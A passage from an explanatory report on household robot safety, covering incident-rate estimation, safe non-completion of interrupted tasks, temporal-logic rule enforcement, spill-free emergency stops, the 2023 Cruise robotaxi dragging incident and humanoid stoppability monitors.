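Independent trials are hard to run in homes because a hazard is often specific to one home. Suppose the robot always fails in the 2% of homes with a certain furniture arrangement and never fails in the others. If the engineers run all 300 trials in one randomly chosen home, they have a 98% chance of seeing no failures. They would then report a failure rate below 1%, although the average across homes is 2%. If they instead run one trial in each of 300 randomly chosen homes, the chance of seeing no failures is only 0.2%.

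### Fourteen incidents of their own kind

Engineers can also use a robot fleet's incident records to estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If 14 of 200 recorded incidents are of types that occurred only once, the estimate is 14/200, or 7%.

Of the 200 incidents in the record, 14 are each the only one of their type, so each would have been a surprise to someone who knew only the other 199. The estimate assumes that the next incident has about the same chance, 7%, of being a new type. In a fleet with ten incidents a month, engineers should at first expect a new type about every six weeks.

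The number depends on how they define a type. More types will occur only once if they distinguish a dropped pitcher from a dropped vase than if they record both as "dropped object". The record also has to be complete, and hospital injury reports are not.

Both calculations assume that the future resembles the past, but homes change. A baby learns to crawl, a grandmother moves in with her medicines, or the family buys a space heater in November. Three hundred trials in summer include no heaters, so the 1% limit does not apply to winter. The robot also changes when the manufacturer updates its software to fix a failure. Strictly speaking, the earlier trials then tested a different robot, and the count starts again. A new type of hazard can also appear in many homes at once, for instance when a popular new appliance goes on sale, and no record of earlier incidents would reflect it.

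Even when the assumptions hold, a rate does not describe the hazard. The 7% could consist of scratched skirting boards or of children swallowing pills. Engineers can use the rate to decide whether to keep testing, whether to sell the robot or how many people to assign to investigating incidents. They cannot use it to write a template, because a guard has to specify a cord, a lid or a distance. The robot cannot use it to judge a particular command either, because it applies to the fleet's next incident. Uncertainty in the robot's world model can serve as a warning when a command arrives, but the block-tower experiments showed that a hazard can go unflagged when it looks familiar, and lamps, cords and pitchers are all familiar.

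## An interrupted household task: when stopping causes harm

Several systems in the earlier cases respond to danger by stopping. The rice filter freezes the arm, UNISafe halts and asks for help, and SafeGate takes no further action after a violation. But a robot that halts partway through a task may be holding a cup of hot coffee, and wax keeps heating if the arm leaves the pan on the hotplate.

In October 2026, Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, included this problem in their proposal for household robots. Their definition of open-world safety also covers tasks that a robot cannot finish. They call the outcome safe non-completion if the task ends in a stable state and without harm. For example, if a new request arrives while the robot is carrying a hot drink, the robot has to put the drink somewhere safe before it does anything else, because cancelling the delivery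 in software would leave the drink in its hand.

### Two conditions

The proposal requires two conditions to hold from the request to the physical outcome. Protection validity means the constraints the robot enforces still express the safety requirement, given the current situation and all relevant earlier events. Protection viability means the robot still has a way to satisfy those constraints.

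Suppose the requirement is not to spill the drink on any person or animal, and the robot enforces it with a constraint to stay half a metre away from people. When a dog walks in, the constraint is no longer valid because it covers only people. If the robot adds dogs to the constraint only when it is already too close to the dog to slow down without spilling the drink, the constraint is valid again but no longer viable.

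In classical terms, validity requires the right state and failure set, and viability requires the robot to be outside the resulting unsafe set and have a working fallback. A robot with the wrong failure set can therefore seem to have a safe fallback when it has none.

Tsai and colleagues assume that the parts of the robot that carry out tasks may fail but cannot bypass the safety mechanism. They also assume that the robot has enough information, time and control to take a safe action. If it can no longer prevent harm, the aim is to limit the harm and recover. The second assumption excludes some of the hardest cases. A robot that cannot detect heat, for instance, may not have enough information to handle hot wax safely.

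### A folded cloth

In another of their examples, a robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse the cloth, but is interrupted. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so it could still have paint on it that isn't visible.

A constraint on the current image cannot express the rule against using a dirty cloth, because a clean cloth and one with paint on it can look the same. The opaque rice bottle posed the same problem, but the robot needed another sensor to solve it. With the cloth, the robot only has to remember that it used it to wipe up paint.

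The state can carry this history as a memory m alongside the present physical description s. An update rule g changes m whenever a relevant event e occurs, such as contact with paint. The failure set then includes every pair (s, m) in which the cloth touches the chair while m marks it as painted. The safety equation keeps its form:

V(s, m) = min{ ℓ(s, m), max over a of V(f(s, a), g(m, e)) },

where e is the event that follows from action a. The Deception Game extended the state in a similar way, with the robot's belief about a person.

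If the robot could measure the paint in the cloth, that quantity would belong in s and this rule would need no memory. Other rules are about the past itself. For example, a rule in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) lets a robot visit a hallway at most three times, and nothing in the hallway shows how often it has been there.

### Rules about the order of events

Engineers can write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule for the cloth is

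always ( painted → ( no contact with clean things until verified clean ) ).

A program can turn this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. The automaton for the cloth needs three states: unrestricted, restricted and violated. Its current state serves as the memory m.

"Until" has a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, someone must eventually clean the cloth, so leaving it dirty in the sink at the end of the day would violate the rule. The weak version only forbids contact while the cloth is dirty, which suits a robot that may have to abandon a task.

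The Safety Chip system applies such rules to a robot whose plans come from a language model. A person states the rules in English, the language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. An automaton then tests each action the model proposes. If an action would break a rule, the system rejects it and gives the model the reason so it can try again.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order for entering four rooms, and the other also covered objects. The table shows how often the robot obeyed all the rules.

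| How the robot received the rules | Room rules | Object rules |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 38% | 30% |
| In the language model's instructions | 56% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 84% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by an expert | 100% | 100% |

The scores in the bottom row were almost guaranteed, because the simulator supplied the true state of every object and the program rejected any action that broke a formula. The third row is more informative because it shows how much mistranslation worsens the results. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better in the second and third rows.

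The rules can also forbid stopping. In a test with a Spot robot, the language model tried to end the task after the robot put a book on a shelf. The program rejected this because the rules still required the robot to put the mail on an office table and visit the television. Such a rule could keep a robot from ending a delivery with the drink still in its hand, although it would not specify where to put the drink.

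Safety Chip checks high-level actions such as "grab book". *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal rules to the robot's detailed movements in simulation. One of its ten rule templates forbids contact with clean things after contamination until the robot has sanitised whatever was contaminated. Others require the robot to keep a stable grip until release, or a released object to come to rest.

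An ordinary automaton stays in its "violated" state permanently once a robot breaks a rule. Huang and colleagues add a recovery condition that resets the automaton, so they can also measure how long a violation lasts and whether it happens again. This suits a household, where a robot that has already smeared paint on one chair should still keep the cloth off the next.

They tested seven robot policies and counted violations per opportunity, such as each time the robot grasped an object. In one of the two simulators, this rate rose from about 0.03 in the shortest tasks to 0.075 in the longest. Successful runs also contained violations. In tasks that involved plating or serving food, the rate was higher in successful runs (about 0.10) than in all runs (about 0.06).

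Huang and colleagues also conclude that more capable policies can be less safe. The evidence is weak, since it comes from five policies in one simulator and the correlation is not statistically significant. In the other simulator, the more successful policies were clearly safer. The contamination results do not help compare policies either, because the tasks themselves cause the contamination.

### What should lift a restriction

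In SafeManip, the simulator reports whether something is clean. A real robot has to decide when to treat "verified clean" as true, and the automaton does not check that decision. The table shows two robots with the same rule for the cloth. The first lifts the restriction when its task record marks the rinse as complete, and the second lifts it only after an inspection.

| Event | Robot that relies on its task record | Robot that inspects |
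|---|---|---|
| Wipes up the paint | Restricted | Restricted |
| Starts to rinse | Restricted | Restricted |
| Interruption, after which the record is marked "cleaned" | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| Request to wipe the chair | Wipes the chair | Unfolds and checks the cloth |

Tsai and colleagues want the robot to distinguish between an attempted action, a completed action and a verified physical change. They propose an "evidence-gated" memory that stores each restriction with the object it applies to, the evidence for it and the evidence needed to lift it. A new observation of the same cloth, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model of rinsing could lift the restriction. Without such evidence, the robot keeps the restriction and can check again, rewash the cloth or ask for help.

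They do not specify how strong the evidence must be. Suppose there is an even chance that paint remains after the interrupted rinse, and that an inspection detects remaining paint nine times out of ten and never reports paint on a clean cloth. After one inspection that finds nothing, the chance of paint is 1 in 11. A second, independent inspection that also finds nothing reduces it to about 1 in 100. But if both inspections miss the same fold, the second adds nothing. Under strict requirements, a robot that rarely obtains proof will also accumulate restrictions until it can hardly use anything in the house.

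Safety also depends on who may lift a restriction. If a homeowner has closed a room to the robot, a guest should not be able to reopen it by asking the robot to fetch something from inside. Tsai and colleagues suggest giving the robot's model separate inputs for the task and the protection, and adding an external check on who may change the protection. With this design, neither a request nor a warning label could change the protection.

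SafeMem, a system by Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), records objects and their relationships in a graph and keeps them there after they leave the camera's view. A language model then uses the graph to look for hazards in each proposed action, and the robot replans if it finds one. Li and colleagues report that this substantially increased the rate of tasks completed safely, both on a benchmark and on a real robot. Such a memory helps with hazards the robot can't currently see, but the robot could remember where the cloth is without knowing whether the rinse worked.

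### A stop that spills the drink

A robot that has the right restriction in its memory still needs a safe way to obey it. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, point out that abrupt braking can cause a hazardous spill. Their system calculates the fastest stop that keeps liquid in an open container, and they tested it in simulation and on a Franka arm. In one trajectory that Tsai and colleagues cite, a stop that ignored the liquid took 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A stop that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees.

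The difference of 0.14 seconds can determine whether any safe response exists. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, slows down evenly and can stop in only these two ways. The hard stop takes 37 cm and the gentle one takes 44 cm. If someone steps out 40 cm ahead, the hard stop avoids her but spills the drink. With the gentle stop, the drink doesn't spill before the collision, but the robot hits her at about 0.28 m/s.

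A filter that checks only for collisions would classify this state as safe, and so would one that checks only for spills. Each hazard can be avoided on its own, but no action avoids both. The unsafe set for the two harms together can therefore be larger than the union of the two separate unsafe sets. The same state is safe with an empty cup, so a filter calibrated on empty cups would act too late with a full one. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot protect the person first and then limit the spill.

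### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise's report on the accident to California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024) includes a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired and that relied on Cruise's data.

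The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only if it had started braking by then. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at about 30 km/h. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. By the time the software reacted, the taxi could no longer avoid the collision, so viability had failed.

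The dragging had a different cause. The software's fallbacks for a collision included an emergency stop and a less drastic manoeuvre, pulling over in the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software did not accept its position as a valid place to stop. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again and reached about 12 km/h.

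Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, when a stationary car might cause another accident, but it is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or under it. In Tsai and colleagues' terms, validity failed because the software enforced a rule about where to stop, while the requirement was not to injure the woman further. Viability was intact, because the taxi had already stopped and could have stayed where it was.

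The label "side impact" had the same effect as the entry "cleaned" in the robot's task record. The software kept it even though the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. The taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, because one wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a fault. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

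Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases. This corrects the fallback for that kind of accident, but a car that stops on a railway crossing should not stay there.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is a common emergency stop for a factory arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the emergency stop as a behaviour in which a fallback controller has to keep the robot balanced, control its contacts with the surroundings and bring it to a safe final posture.

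This controller cannot succeed from every state. Sun and colleagues use simulation to train a monitor that estimates whether an emergency stop would work from the robot's current state. They have run it on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. The estimate applies to only one fallback, and it may no longer hold if the robot picks up a heavy load that the training did not cover.

According to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address the hazards of mobile robots that actively balance. Some of these robots were already working in industry. In June 2026, ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under review. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier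 that takes part in the working group. If the group keeps to that timeline, the standard will be ready around mid-2028. It will apply only to industrial environments, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home kitchen.

### Changing one fact at a time

Tsai and colleagues propose more paired tests like the one with the lamp's cord. Each would change one fact that matters for safety, to check whether a robot's protection depends on the right facts.

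| What changes | What stays the same | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| The rinse was verified, interrupted or only recorded as complete | The final scene | The robot's response, and the paint left on the cloth and transferred to the fabric |
| The container is empty or full | The delivery, and the obstacle that moves into the robot's path | Clearance, spills, balance and any human help |
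| The glass is cold, warm or dangerously hot | The request to hand it to someone | Whether the robot changes its behaviour |

Washable paint, replaceable fabric and a padded obstacle would keep the tests themselves safe.

Paired tests also catch a robot that refuses everything. In ten pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe version, it would get ten of the twenty scenes right but never both versions of any pair. A robot that guessed at random would get both versions right in about a quarter of the pairs.

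For the delivery, the testers would first measure when a safe stop is still possible with each load, then let the robot choose when to act. If it failed, they could tell whether it had acted too late or whether no robot could have succeeded. For the cloth, they would also vary the task in between and add similar cloths, to check that the robot still applies the restriction to the right one.

Simulation could help find the facts worth testing. A program would start from realistic household tasks, vary conditions such as temperature or friction, and keep the variations that bring the robot closer to harm or leave it fewer ways to recover. Some runs would begin with whatever the previous task left behind, such as a contaminated gripper, because a home does not reset between tasks. Tsai and colleagues would then repeat the dangerous cases in a physical test arena, where they suggest holding an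 annual competition.

### An agenda without a tested robot

Tsai and colleagues propose a research agenda and have not built such a robot or run any of these tests. Their evidence comes from other people's experiments with separate components. Safety Chip shows that an automaton can enforce a rule when its information is correct, and the Franka arm shows that a stopping controller can account for a known liquid. It remains open whether a robot could notice that its cup is full, update the rule, recalculate its stopping distance and still brake in time.

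Viability is especially hard to establish in unfamiliar conditions, because the robot has to predict whether its fallback will work there. The simulated car in the slippery zone hit the obstacle because its world model made wrong predictions with high confidence. Tsai and colleagues suggest combining a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast controller that reacts to danger. They acknowledge that the controller would need enough context to respond correctly before the slow model finishes, and that a requirement could lose its meaning when passed between the two.

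They also discuss the objection that sufficiently capable robots will handle these problems without separate protection. They answer that a robot can still act safely when it reaches the limits of its capability. For example, a robot that cannot complete a delivery may still be able to steady the drink, set it down away from people or ask for help. This is plausible, but a capable robot might learn to do the same without a separate safety mechanism. Running the same tests on two equally capable robots, only one of which has the mechanism, would show how much it adds.
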